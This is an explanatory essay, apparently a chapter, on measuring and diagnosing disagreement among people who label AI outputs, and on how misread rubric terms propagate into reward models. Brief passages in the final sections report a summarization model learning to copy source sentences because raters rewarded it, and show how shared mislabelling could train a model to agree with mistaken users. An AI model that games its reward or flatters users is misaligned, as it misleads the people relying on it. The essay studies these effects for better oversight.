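When nearly every answer is "no", two raters will match most of the time by chance. That leaves little room to do better than chance, and a few disagreements use up much of it. The raters in the second column understand the term exactly as well as those in the first, so the developer shouldn't conclude from 0.40 that the definition is unclear.

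The low score still indicates a problem with the labels. A rater says yes to an average of 8.6 out of every 100 answers in the second column, and only 3.8 of those 8.6 are actually sycophantic. If the developer trained a model on these labels, more than half of its examples of sycophancy would be wrong. It's therefore useful to report the last two rows of the table beside kappa, along with how often each rater used each label.

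A developer can also test the raters on a set with more sycophantic answers than usual. Kappa on this set is a better measure of whether they can apply the term, but it holds only for that set, so the developer still needs a random sample of ordinary answers to estimate the quality of the actual feedback data.

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends reporting confidence intervals and analysing the pattern of disagreements. For two raters and $n$ independent answers, a rough standard error for kappa is

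$$SE \approx \frac{1}{1 - p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1 - p_o)}{n}}$$

where $p_o$ is observed agreement and $p_e$ is chance agreement. In the example with 100 answers and a kappa of 0.58, the standard error is about 0.08, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.75. Smaller tests are much less precise. If both sets of factual-accuracy labels in Rao and Callison-Burch's 50 conversations called 72% of them accurate, which is the share in the full collection, the interval around 0.62 would run from about 0.37 to 0.87.

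The formula is unreliable for small samples and rare labels, so a bootstrap is safer. Software repeatedly draws a new sample from the original answers, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa each time. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. When a project has several answers to each prompt, the software should draw whole prompts, with all their answers, because raters tend to have the same disputes about answers to the same prompt.

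Neither method accounts for the small number of raters tested. A developer that wants to know how future raters will do has to test many raters and resample them too. Accuracy on divergence items also needs an interval, because a rater who gets 14 of 20 right might have a true accuracy from about 48% to 85%.

### Asking the same rater again

Raters disagree partly because each of them is inconsistent. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers label the same texts twice, two weeks apart. The four tasks, each with 50 texts, included judging whether a text was offensive. Of the 30 people who started, 16 completed both rounds.

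Workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched another worker's label 66.7% of the time, so they contradicted themselves about three-quarters as often as they contradicted each other. Someone who measured only the disagreement between workers might have attributed all of it to differences between people. The researchers had chosen texts on which earlier raters disagreed, so self-agreement would probably be higher on ordinary texts.

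Abercrombie and colleagues suggest interpreting the two measures together. If raters are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other, they probably hold different views. If they are also inconsistent with themselves, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the raters may have done poor work. This is a sensible idea, but the researchers' own test did not support it. Two experts classified the disputed texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but they agreed poorly (scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks), and their classifications did not explain which texts had high or low agreement.

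Repeat ratings also can't identify reversion by themselves, because a rater who always takes "sycophantic" to mean flattering will give the same labels two weeks later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the same point about "helpful" in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. One rater may take the word to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent.

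Two studies cited by Abercrombie and colleagues found that people rated the same items less consistently as the interval between ratings grew, one over periods from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. Repeats within a single session may therefore measure memory as much as judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, preferably in another session and always with at least 20 other items in between.

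In their example, five raters each label 2,000 items at 50 cents per label. Repeating 5% adds 500 labels and $250 to a budget of $5,000. Each rater repeats 100 items, enough to estimate a self-agreement of 75% to within about 8 percentage points. The researchers' suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats would leave a margin of error of about 20 points, which is small enough to identify someone answering almost at random but too large to rank ordinary raters.

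### Asking a different question

Raters may disagree about an answer partly because of how they are asked to judge it. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 prompts, each with two answers, from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The students judged the same material in two tasks. In one, they rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer and indicated how much better it was. Two students judged each item, and the researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

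| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement between students on individual ratings (weighted kappa) | 0.48 |
| Agreement between students on comparisons (weighted kappa) | 0.43 |
| Same student, same preference in both tasks | 60% |
| Overlap between the most disputed items in the two tasks | 0.25 |

The two tasks are not interchangeable, though a developer who looked only at their similar agreement scores might miss this. A student's ratings implied the same preference as that student's direct choice only 60% of the time. Most of the other cases involved a tie in one of the tasks, and outright reversals made up about 12%. The overlap between the most disputed items in each task was also low, at 0.25, where 1 would mean the items were exactly the same.

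Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that labelling difficulty depends more on task design than on individual items. That may be true, but the students did not repeat either task in its original form. Some crowd workers in Abercrombie and colleagues' study changed their answers when the question stayed the same, so some students probably would have too. With only two students per item, one odd rating could also put an item among the most disputed in one task and not the other. To isolate the effect of the question, a developer should have some raters repeat the original task while others switch tasks.

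The study also shows why a developer shouldn't improve an agreement score by deleting disputed items. Removing items on which students differed by at least 3 points raised weighted kappa from 0.48 to 0.70 for the ratings and from 0.43 to 0.72 for the comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev treat the remaining data as high quality, but kappa was bound to rise once the largest disagreements were gone. In the earlier example of 100 answers, deleting every disputed one would raise kappa from 0.58 to 1.00. It would also remove all 20 divergence items, so a model trained on the rest would have no examples showing whether "sycophantic" refers to tone or endorsement.

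### Removing inconsistent raters

Deleting raters can be risky too. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, in which one person saw the greeting "Hello" with the same friendly reply three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. That person was not necessarily careless. It's hard to see what stable opinion anyone could have about such an exchange, so the question may not have had a meaningful answer.

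For PluriHarms, the researchers calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater $a$ and harm theme $t$, such as self-harm or privacy:

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of } a\text{'s ratings in random sets of prompts}}$$

Raters with below-median inconsistency rated prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out raters with high ratios changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix describes simulations that drew five raters at a time. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent ones changed the majority verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent ones changed it for 11.

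Despite its name, the ratio measures how widely a person's scores vary within a theme, not whether they contradict themselves. A careful rater who gave 95 to a request for instructions on self-harm and 10 to a question about its warning signs would look inconsistent, while someone who gave every prompt on that theme 90 would look very consistent. The 18.6% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of prompts whose original label was wrong. Removing the same number of raters at random would probably also change some verdicts, since a few votes can tip a close majority.

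The finding still matters to anyone who filters raters, because removing people with varied scores from this dataset would make the remaining ratings stricter about harm. That would be a change in policy, even though a developer might regard it as routine quality control. Before removing anyone, the developer should compare the average labels with and without those raters, and check the raters' accuracy on items whose correct label is clear.

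### Separating four causes

Four common causes of disagreement are unclear wording, reversion, real differences in values, and carelessness. Each tends to produce a different pattern of ratings if the test set includes clear control items, divergence items, borderline items, and repeats.

| Cause | Control items | Divergence items | Borderline items | Repeat ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | Mostly correct | Mostly correct, unless the unclear line applies | Disputes concentrate on one feature | Inconsistent where raters are guessing, consistent where each has settled on a reading |
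| Reversion | Mostly correct | Wrong, with the everyday label | Labels lean towards the everyday meaning | Consistent |
| Difference in values | Mostly correct | Wrong if the rater refuses to apply the definition | Labels follow the rater's stated view | Consistent |
| Carelessness | Often wrong | Wrong about as often as on control items | No clear pattern | Inconsistent |

These patterns follow from the causes themselves, but no study here has tested the whole scheme, and Abercrombie and colleagues' simpler version failed. The developer should therefore treat a diagnosis as a guess and check it by changing something.

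A workable order is to start with the cheapest checks:

1. Score every rater on control items. Those who do badly may be careless, but they may also lack time or knowledge of the subject, so look at their deadlines and the topics they got wrong.
2. Score the remaining raters on divergence items, separately for each direction. A rater who passes cold acceptances may still handle warm corrections properly.
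3. Ask raters who gave the everyday label which label the rubric requires, and why they chose theirs.
4. Collect the answers that still divide careful raters and sort them by feature, such as hedged language or an omission.
5. Change the suspected cause and have raters label new items of the same kind. Leave a comparison group with the old version.

Here are invented results for four raters on the "sycophantic" project.

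| Rater | Control items correct (of 40) | Divergence items correct (of 20) | Same label on repeat (of 20) | Label the rater thinks the rubric requires | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 38 | 19 | 18 | Stipulated | No problem |
| Ben | 38 | 2 | 18 | Everyday | Reversion |
| Carla | 38 | 3 | 18 | Stipulated | Difference in values |
| Dev | 29 | 14 | 12 | Usually stipulated | Carelessness |

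Ben's and Carla's ratings are almost identical, so no agreement score could distinguish the two raters, but their explanations can. Ben thinks the rubric counts compliments as sycophantic. Carla knows it doesn't, but thinks gushing praise manipulates people and ought to count. If she had said she'd forgotten the rule, reversion would be the better diagnosis. Dev is right about 72% of the time on both kinds of item. Someone who made random mistakes at that rate would repeat their own label on about 12 of 20 items (60%).

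Unclear wording is easier to find by comparing answers than by comparing raters. Suppose 15 of 60 borderline answers contain a hedge such as "arguably", and careful raters split on nine of those but on only three of the other 45. The rule about leaning towards a claim is probably the cause. The dispute over omissions in "factual accuracy" follows the same pattern.

When raters read a term differently, their disagreement can look like a difference in values. Adding a line to the definition helps to distinguish the two causes. If raters then agree on how to label new hedged answers, the wording caused the disagreement. If some raters can explain the new line correctly but still object to the label it requires, they probably disagree with the policy.

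### Fitting the remedy to the cause

When raters differ because of carelessness, having more raters per answer can help, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each rater is wrong 20% of the time, the majority vote of three raters is wrong about 10% of the time. The developer can also remove the worst raters and have others redo their ratings.

When raters revert to the everyday reading of a term, a majority vote makes the labels worse if most of them share that reading. Ben needs contrast pairs, practice with feedback and a retest on new items where the everyday and rubric meanings differ. His existing labels are probably fine where the two meanings agree, so the developer can save money by having someone else relabel only the warm corrections and cold acceptances. The developer would need a way to find those answers, perhaps by asking separate questions about praise and endorsement.

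When the wording is unclear, the developer should rewrite the relevant line, add a borderline example and relabel the affected answers. Retraining raters on the old definition would waste time, and marking them down for a choice the rubric left open would be unfair. If careful raters still disagree after two or three revisions, the distinction may be too fine to be worth keeping.

How to handle a difference in values depends on whether raters are supposed to apply the developer's definition of a term or their own. Because the developer has defined "sycophantic" here, it can ask Carla to apply that definition and record her objection separately, or move her to other criteria. If the developer had asked for raters' own views, her labels would be valid data, and the percentage of raters who share her view would need a confidence interval based on the number of raters.

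## Checking that raters agree on the intended meaning

A developer can follow every step so far and still end up with raters who agree closely on the wrong meaning. Discussing disputed answers and rewriting unclear lines tend to raise agreement, but kappa rises just as much when raters settle on a meaning the rubric's author didn't intend. In the earlier calculation with 100 answers, two raters who both reverted had a perfect kappa. The developer needs evidence from outside the group to find out which meaning the raters have settled on.

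### Six pairs of researchers with the same definitions

Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, tested what happens when several teams raise their agreement separately. Twelve researchers, all co-authors of the paper, formed six pairs, and each pair acted as an independent research group. They rated chatbots' replies in short conversations from 1 to 5 on three qualities. Every pair started from the same one-line definitions, taken from Howcroft and colleagues:

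- Appropriateness is the degree to which the reply is appropriate in its context.
- Information content is the amount of information the reply conveys.
- Humanlikeness is the degree to which a human could have produced the reply.

The partners in each pair rated 50 replies separately, learned their kappa, and then discussed their differences for up to 30 minutes on a recorded video call. Their target was an average kappa of 0.7 across the three qualities. Pairs 1 and 2 rated the same 50 replies again, in a new order, until they reached the target, then moved on to 50 new ones. Pairs 3 to 6 got new replies every time. Only Pairs 1 and 2 reached 0.7.

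Some of that success probably came from familiarity with particular replies. Agreement fell in both successful pairs when they started their second set of 50, and they passed 0.7 on that set only at the second attempt, after discussing the same replies. A kappa from items that raters have already discussed is therefore weak evidence that they can apply a term to new items.

Partners agreed with each other more than with members of other pairs. The difference was smallest for appropriateness, because every pair had independently decided to ask whether the reply made sense in the conversation. For information content, Pair 1 scored how specific a reply was, while Pair 2 scored its length and whether the information was correct. In one of Pair 1's worked examples, the reply "I've also noticed the drop in quality" to a complaint about fruit gets a 5 because it is specific to the conversation.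 Under Pair 2's guidelines, it would probably get about a 2 because it is one short sentence.

The other four pairs split into two groups, though the pairs had not spoken to one another. Pairs 3 and 6 counted only the new information in the reply. Pairs 4 and 5 also considered the conversation, and gave at least a 3 to a relevant reply that added nothing new. In the fourth round, one member of Pair 5 had a kappa of 0.39 with a member of Pair 4, but no more than 0.09 with anyone in Pairs 3 and 6.

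These readings could reverse a study's findings. The replies came from ten sources, including several chatbots and real people. The early OpenAI model GPT-3 had the highest average for information content in Pair 4's ratings but tied for the lowest in Pair 3's.

Lee and colleagues then gave each pair's written guidelines to workers on Mechanical Turk. To qualify, a worker needed an average kappa above 0.7 with the researchers on a pilot task. Ten people tried out for each of the first two sets of guidelines. Three qualified for the first set and four for the second. The table shows the workers' kappas with one another on the main task.

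| Workers compared | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both used Pair 1's guidelines | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both used Pair 2's guidelines | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One used Pair 1's, the other Pair 2's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Both used Pair 3's guidelines | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Both used Pair 4's guidelines | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Both used Pair 5's guidelines | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
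| Both used Pair 6's guidelines | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Different guidelines from Pairs 3 to 6, average | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Workers with the same guidelines usually agreed more than workers with different ones, but there were exceptions. On information content, workers who shared Pair 1's guidelines agreed slightly less with one another than with workers who used Pair 2's. With so few workers, the smaller differences mean little. The low scores also raise doubts about the pilot, since people who had matched the researchers at 0.7 later agreed with one another on information content at only 0.09 or 0.20. Choosing the best few out of ten on a short test tends to favour people who were lucky.

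Pair 4's guidelines produced the best agreement on information content and humanlikeness, apparently because they scarcely separate the three qualities. All three scores depend largely on whether the reply makes sense, relates to the conversation and adds something new. GPT-3's averages under these guidelines were 4.54, 4.31 and 4.53, so raters seem to have made nearly the same judgement three times. Raters using Pair 4's guidelines also gave human-written replies an average of only 4.14 for humanlikeness, compared with 4.50 to 4.95 under the other pairs' guidelines. A developer who chose the guidelines with the highest kappa would have picked the ones that perhaps measure humanlikeness least well.

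Lee and colleagues compare each pair's rules to common law, which grows from precedents and differs between countries. They warn researchers against treating reliability as a proxy for validity or reproducibility, and they recommend publishing the whole process of writing guidelines so that others can judge the choices. The experiment supports the warning, because agreement within a pair did not carry over to other people. However, it had no pairs who rated without discussion, so it cannot show that the discussions caused the pairs to diverge. It also cannot show which pair was right, because nobody had fixed a meaning beyond the one-line definitions.

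### Crowd workers, experts and automated graders

Two groups of raters can each be fairly consistent and still give ratings that have almost nothing in common. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of summaries that 16 systems produced from 100 news articles. Five crowd workers and three experts who had written about automatic summarization followed the same instructions to score every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

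At first the crowd workers agreed with one another more than the experts did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 against 0.41. The experts then reviewed the scores on which they differed by more than two points, with one another's scores visible, and their alpha rose to 0.71. The correlation between the two groups' average scores for each summary was close to 0.

The crowd workers' disagreements were also similar across all four qualities. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that workers may not have distinguished the qualities well enough, so their overall impression of a summary influenced every score. That would explain how people's "coherence" scores can agree moderately without measuring coherence.

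*HaRiM+* (2022) reanalyzes the same data and finds that the two groups' average scores appear unrelated when plotted against each other. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) reports, from the same data, that the experts agreed with one another much more than the crowd workers did on how to rank the systems for relevance. Neither result proves that the experts were right, and their alpha of 0.71 is weak evidence because they reached it partly by seeing one another's scores. But the crowd workers had the higher alpha in the first round, so anyone choosing between the groups on that basis would have chosen the crowd workers.

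Han and Kim later used the experts' ratings as the human benchmark in an experiment where a language model rewrote the parts of a rubric that five automated graders from three companies disagreed on. The model rewrote at most half of the parts for each quality. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance and used human ratings only to evaluate the result. The table shows the change from the original rubric on all three kinds of material, with 95% confidence intervals.

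| Material | Agreement among graders (alpha) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Conversations about supplied facts | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The last column uses a different measure for each kind of material, so its values can't be compared across materials. Only the rise in alpha on news summaries met the researchers' criteria for an effect. The fall on medical conversations was not significant after they corrected for making nine comparisons.

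Han and Kim also had the same model rewrite an equal number of rubric parts that their method had not selected. On news summaries, rewriting the disputed parts raised alpha by 0.074 more than rewriting these other parts did. Disagreement was therefore a good guide to where the graders read the rubric differently. But on all three kinds of material, agreement with people was slightly higher after the model rewrote the other parts, though chance could explain each difference.

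A plausible reason is that the model had no information about how the human raters had interpreted an unclear line. It could choose one reading and state it clearly, and the graders would then agree on that reading whether or not it matched the raters'. The researchers did not test whether the two rubrics were equivalent, so the rewrite may still have slightly improved agreement with people. Three of the graders also belonged to the same model family as the rewriting model, so its wording may have been especially easy for them to follow.

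The experiment doesn't directly show how human raters respond to a clearer rubric. People can ask the rubric's author what a line means, and they probably share more of the author's background than a language model does. But raters who settle a disputed line among themselves lack the same information that Han and Kim's model lacked, and Lee and colleagues' pairs settled on different readings this way. Han and Kim advise using disagreement to find the ambiguous lines, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those lines should mean. When a definition is stipulated, its author should decide what it means.

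### Confident wording and factual errors

Raters can also make the same mistake without misreading any word. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check chatbots' answers for factual errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Without telling the workers, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to sound cautious and unsure in some answers, and authoritative and persuasive in others. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves, about 60 in each of five styles. The table gives the share of answers in which the crowd workers and the researchers each found a factual error.

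| Chatbot's hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported errors about three times as often in the cautious answers as in the authoritative ones, while the researchers found errors half as often in the cautious answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' figures are rough because they cover only about 60 answers per style, and the researchers knew the purpose of the study. Still, sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap as large as 2.2% against 24.6%.

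Ordinary quality checks would not have caught this. In a related experiment from the same study, workers paid attention and agreed reasonably well. The researchers included answers to the wrong prompt as an attention check, and workers rated them below the other answer on the screen over 97% of the time. Agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, another score that corrects for chance.

The misplaced answers also happened to work as divergence items. The rubric told workers to judge facts "regardless of what the request said", so an accurate answer to the wrong question should have passed. But workers marked misplaced answers as factually wrong more often than answers to the right question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence their ratings on every criterion, as the workers in SummEval may have done.

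The chatbots in this study are long out of date, and newer ones may make fewer or less obvious errors. The result is still relevant to rubric terms because a clear definition of "factually incorrect" didn't help workers who judged by tone. Falling back on the term's everyday meaning doesn't explain this well, since the errors they missed were factually incorrect under both that meaning and the definition. It seems more likely that the workers trusted confident answers and checked them less.

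### Raters who use chatbots

Ratings can also match because several raters consulted the same software. In September 2026, Cox reported that companies had dismissed contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work. One contractor said that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. An internal document told reviewers of contractors' work to judge the overall pattern and not to rely on AI detection software, which it called unreliable. Warning signs included repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Mercor, which hires such contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that some contractors had used AI specifically to rate AI outputs.

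Neither report measures how this affected agreement, but it is fairly safe to infer that shared tools could create false agreement. Suppose that raters working alone label 80% of answers correctly and make independent mistakes. Two of them will agree on 68% of answers. Now suppose that half the raters copy their labels from one chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time and gives them all the same label for a given answer. Agreement rises to 76%, although no rater is more accurate. The accuracy of a three-rater majority vote falls from about 90% to 85%, because shared mistakes do not cancel out.

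Real chatbots don't always give the same score twice. In repeated runs on news summaries, one of Han and Kim's graders gave a different score about a quarter of the time, though another hardly ever did. Raters who used different chatbots would probably share fewer mistakes. On news summaries, scores from three graders made by one company agreed more (average kappa 0.71) than scores from three small graders made by different companies (0.58), but the two groups also differed in model size.

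### Checks on the intended meaning

Many projects publish no evidence that they checked for such problems. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites a finding that only 7 of 71 papers on human evaluation of summaries described any quality control. Four checks seem worthwhile for a term with a stipulated definition, and each can find errors that the others miss.

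The most basic check is to compare raters' labels with reference labels, which the people who wrote the definition should set. Each of them labels a sample alone, without seeing the raters' labels or knowing which model produced an answer. Working alone matters because SummEval's experts agreed much less before they saw one another's scores. The writers then settle their differences and note which line of the definition decided each case. If no line did, they need to revise the definition before anyone blames a rater. When they label a factual criterion, they also have to look up the facts, or confident wording may impress them as easily as it did Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers.

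If two authors' first, separate labels match on only 85% of answers, it would be unreasonable to expect a new rater to match either author much more often. A year into a long project, the authors should relabel some of the old sample without looking at their earlier labels, since their understanding of the term may have shifted.

Developers can also hide divergence items in live work. *UniSumEval* (2024) describes a simpler version for checking summaries against their sources, where researchers inserted random sentences that workers should always mark as factually incorrect. Those sentences check whether workers are paying attention. A hidden warm correction or cold acceptance would also catch an attentive rater who has drifted back to the everyday meaning of "sycophantic" since the comprehension test.

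Suppose a rater judges 200 answers a day, eight of which are hidden divergence items. A careful rater who gets 90% of such items right will get at least six of the eight right on about 96% of days. A rater who reverts half the time will get at least six right on only about 14% of days. One bad day is a reason to look more closely at a rater's work, but not to dismiss the rater. The developer should tell raters that the checks exist, and replace the items often, because raters talk to one another. Cox describes Slack channels in which contractors post examples and ask one another for advice. Raters in such a channel could easily develop their own shared interpretations of the rubric, so someone who knows the intended meaning should answer rubric questions there.

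Raters' written reasons can show that they have reverted to a term's ordinary meaning, even on items where their labels can't. For example, raters would label a warm answer that accepts the Great Wall myth "sycophantic" under either the ordinary or the stipulated meaning. A rater who writes "it confirms the myth because the user believes it" is using the stipulated definition, while one who writes "it flatters the user" probably isn't.

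A rater's reasons can also show that they understood a criterion but misused the form. In a trial run, Han and Kim gave their graders a criterion that an answer meets only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, correctly explained that an answer made up entirely of questions failed, but marked the criterion as met. Another grader made the same error but returned only a score, so the researchers couldn't tell why. People may also make this error with negative criteria, and the remedy would be to reword the criterion rather than teach raters its meaning again.

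Explaining every label would take too long, so a developer might ask raters for reasons on a random 5% of answers. Raters should give each reason in one sentence and quote the passage that decided the label. For a factual criterion, they should name the source they checked. A reviewer who hasn't seen the label can then try to predict it from the reason. Reasons are imperfect evidence, because people can justify a quick impression afterwards, and raters may learn which phrases satisfy reviewers. If several raters give nearly identical reasons, they may be using the same chatbot.

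In the remaining check, a second team works from the written guidelines alone. Its members should resemble the regular raters but have no contact with them, their trainer or their chat channel. The developer should not screen them for agreement with the first team, since that would hide the differences the check is meant to find. Both teams label the same new answers, including divergence items, and the developer compares each team's labels with the reference labels.

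| First team matches the reference labels | Second team matches them | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The written guidelines convey the intended meaning |
| Yes | No | The first team learned the meaning from training or discussion, and the guidelines leave something out |
| No | Yes | The first team has developed its own rules |
| No | No, but the two teams agree | Both teams are reverting, or the guidelines describe something other than what the authors meant |
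| No | No, and the teams disagree | The guidelines are unclear |

The evidence for this check comes mainly from Lee and colleagues, whose crowd workers were in much the same position as a second team. The check is the most expensive of the four, but a small team and a few dozen answers should be enough to find a large gap. The best time to run it is before hiring many more raters, because they will depend on the written guidelines more than the original team did.

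### Terms that involve values

A serious objection to these checks is that no reference label exists for a term like "harmful". People disagree about harm for good reasons, and an answer key may only make one group's opinion look like fact. Lee and colleagues themselves conclude that a "ground truth" value is difficult to reach when people have no strong shared understanding of a quality.

The objection is right about terms that raters are meant to interpret for themselves. A developer who chooses descriptive annotation wants raters' honest views and should not mark those views wrong. The developer can still check whether raters understood the question. A rater who was asked for a personal opinion but reports what most people would think has made a mistake, whatever the opinion is. The developer can find such mistakes by reading raters' written reasons, or by using a second team from the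 same population and comparing the two teams' percentages instead of individual labels.

In prescriptive annotation, a reference label records only what the definition implies for a particular answer, and people who disagree about values can often agree on that. Carla, in the earlier example, objected to the rule about compliments but still knew which label it required.

Some definitions contain value-laden words of their own. If a rubric defines "harmful" as "likely to cause unreasonable risk", its writers may still disagree about what is unreasonable after discussing an answer and revising the wording. They should leave such answers without a reference label and report how many there are. If they agree on 70 of 100 answers, they can measure raters' accuracy on those 70, but nobody should quote the result as accuracy on all 100. For the other 30, the developer can keep the spread of ratings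 or have a panel decide.

Reference labels also can't show that a definition is good. If a rubric's definition of "harmful" leaves out politely worded discrimination, raters who don't mark it as harmful will still match the labels. Raters are often the first to notice such a gap, so the form should let them record an objection without changing their label.

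## How a misread term reaches the trained model

When a developer's checks miss a misreading, the mislabelled answers go into training. Scattered mistakes do fairly little harm, because training combines many ratings and the mistakes partly cancel out. A misreading that most raters share doesn't cancel out, and even if the majority is modest, training can make the model follow the misreading almost every time.

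### Random mistakes and shared ones

Suppose several raters judge each answer and the majority decides the label. In one project, each rater is randomly wrong 30% of the time. In another, nobody makes random mistakes, but 60% of raters take "sycophantic" in its everyday sense instead of the rubric's. On divergence items, where the two senses lead to different labels, a rater picked at random from the second project is right only 40% of the time.

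| Raters per answer | Majority right, 30% random mistakes | Majority right on divergence items, 60% revert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

Paying for more raters improves the labels in the first project and makes them worse in the second.

The 32% applies when five new raters judge each answer. If the same five judge every answer, there is a 68% chance that at least three of them revert, in which case the majority is wrong on every divergence item in the project.

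A count of wrong labels would not show the difference between the two projects. If one answer in five is a divergence item, a vote of five raters leaves about 14% of all labels wrong in the project with reversion and about 16% in the project with random mistakes. But the mistakes from reversion all fall on the cases the author wrote the definition for.

### What the reward model learns

Suppose raters choose the less sycophantic of two answers about the Great Wall, the warm correction and the cold acceptance. Under the stipulated definition, the warm correction is the right choice, and a share $q$ of raters picks the wrong one. Let $d$ be the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. Under the preference model given earlier, the predicted chance that a rater picks the right answer is $1/(1 + e^{-d})$. Training looks for the $d$ that makes the raters' actual choices most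 likely, which is the one where the predicted chance equals the actual share:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}} = 1 - q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

| Share of raters choosing the wrong answer | Fitted difference $d$ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 |
| 30% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | −0.41 |
| 80% | −1.39 |

If raters make random mistakes 30% of the time, the reward model still scores the right answer higher, though by less than it should. Once more than half the raters choose the wrong answer, the model scores that answer higher, and more ratings of the same kind only reinforce the error.

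The next stage of training exaggerates the preference. Developers usually penalize the main model for moving away from its original behaviour, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, training multiplies the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the reward model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model can give only these two answers, which start out equally likely. If 30% of raters chose wrongly, the trained model gives the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. If 60% chose wrongly, it gives the wrong answer about 98% of the time. Real training stops well short of this theoretical result, but it changes the model in the same direction.

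The outcome may be milder, because a real model could also give a cold correction, which is good under both meanings. Reversion then mainly reduces how much the model gains by correcting the user. When two answers have the same tone but one corrects the user and the other accepts the error, the 60% of raters who judge by tone see no difference, and half of them will guess wrong. As a result, 30% of all choices are wrong, and the model gains 0.85 points for a correction. It would gain 2.20 if everyone applied the definition and made random mistakes 10% of the time.

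The difference between the two sets of ratings matters when something else rewards agreement. If a separate "helpful" score gives agreeable answers a 1-point advantage and the developer adds the two scores, the model trained on the first set learns to go along with mistaken users, while the model trained on the second learns to correct them.

Developers often test a reward model by checking how well it predicts choices held out from training. This test won't reveal the misreading if the same raters made those choices. Suppose the everyday and stipulated meanings of a term agree on 80% of comparisons, and 60% of raters revert to the everyday meaning on the rest. A reward model that has learned the everyday meaning would predict 92% of individual choices, while one that has learned the stipulated meaning would predict 88%, so a developer who relied on this test would pick the wrong model.

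### OpenAI's summaries, 2019 and 2020

In an early case from OpenAI, what raters rewarded differed from what researchers wanted. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 choices in which raters picked the best of four summaries. The resulting model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, but raters preferred its summaries even to reference summaries written by people.

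The researchers told raters to penalize inaccuracy but gave them no rule about copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and the researchers suspected that some raters looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. It would be a stretch to call this reversion, because there was no copying rule for raters to ignore. The reward model learned what the raters actually rewarded, and the main model learned to produce it.

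In the same project, while the researchers were training a model to continue texts in a positive tone, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty for departing from ordinary language. Raters had been giving sexually explicit text very low ratings, as instructed, so the model soon wrote nothing else, though its text remained fluent. A negative $d$ has a similar effect on a smaller scale, and readers can't detect it from the fluency of the output.

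*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes the earlier problem as a mismatch between the quality researchers wanted the model to learn and the quality raters evaluated. The researchers gave the new raters detailed instructions and training, answered their questions in a shared chat room, sent them regular feedback and monitored their agreement with the researchers throughout. Raters then agreed with researchers on 77% (±2 points) of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73% (±4 points), so the raters had little room to improve.

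According to the researchers, the new summaries beat both human-written references and summaries from much larger models trained only on human examples. But they had also changed several other things. Raters now compared two summaries instead of four, the researchers collected ratings in large batches instead of during training, and the models were bigger. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the instructions, the feedback or the other changes. Comparing the two projects' agreement figures wouldn't answer this either, because matching someone's choice among four summaries is harder than matching it between two.

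### The same words on a different form

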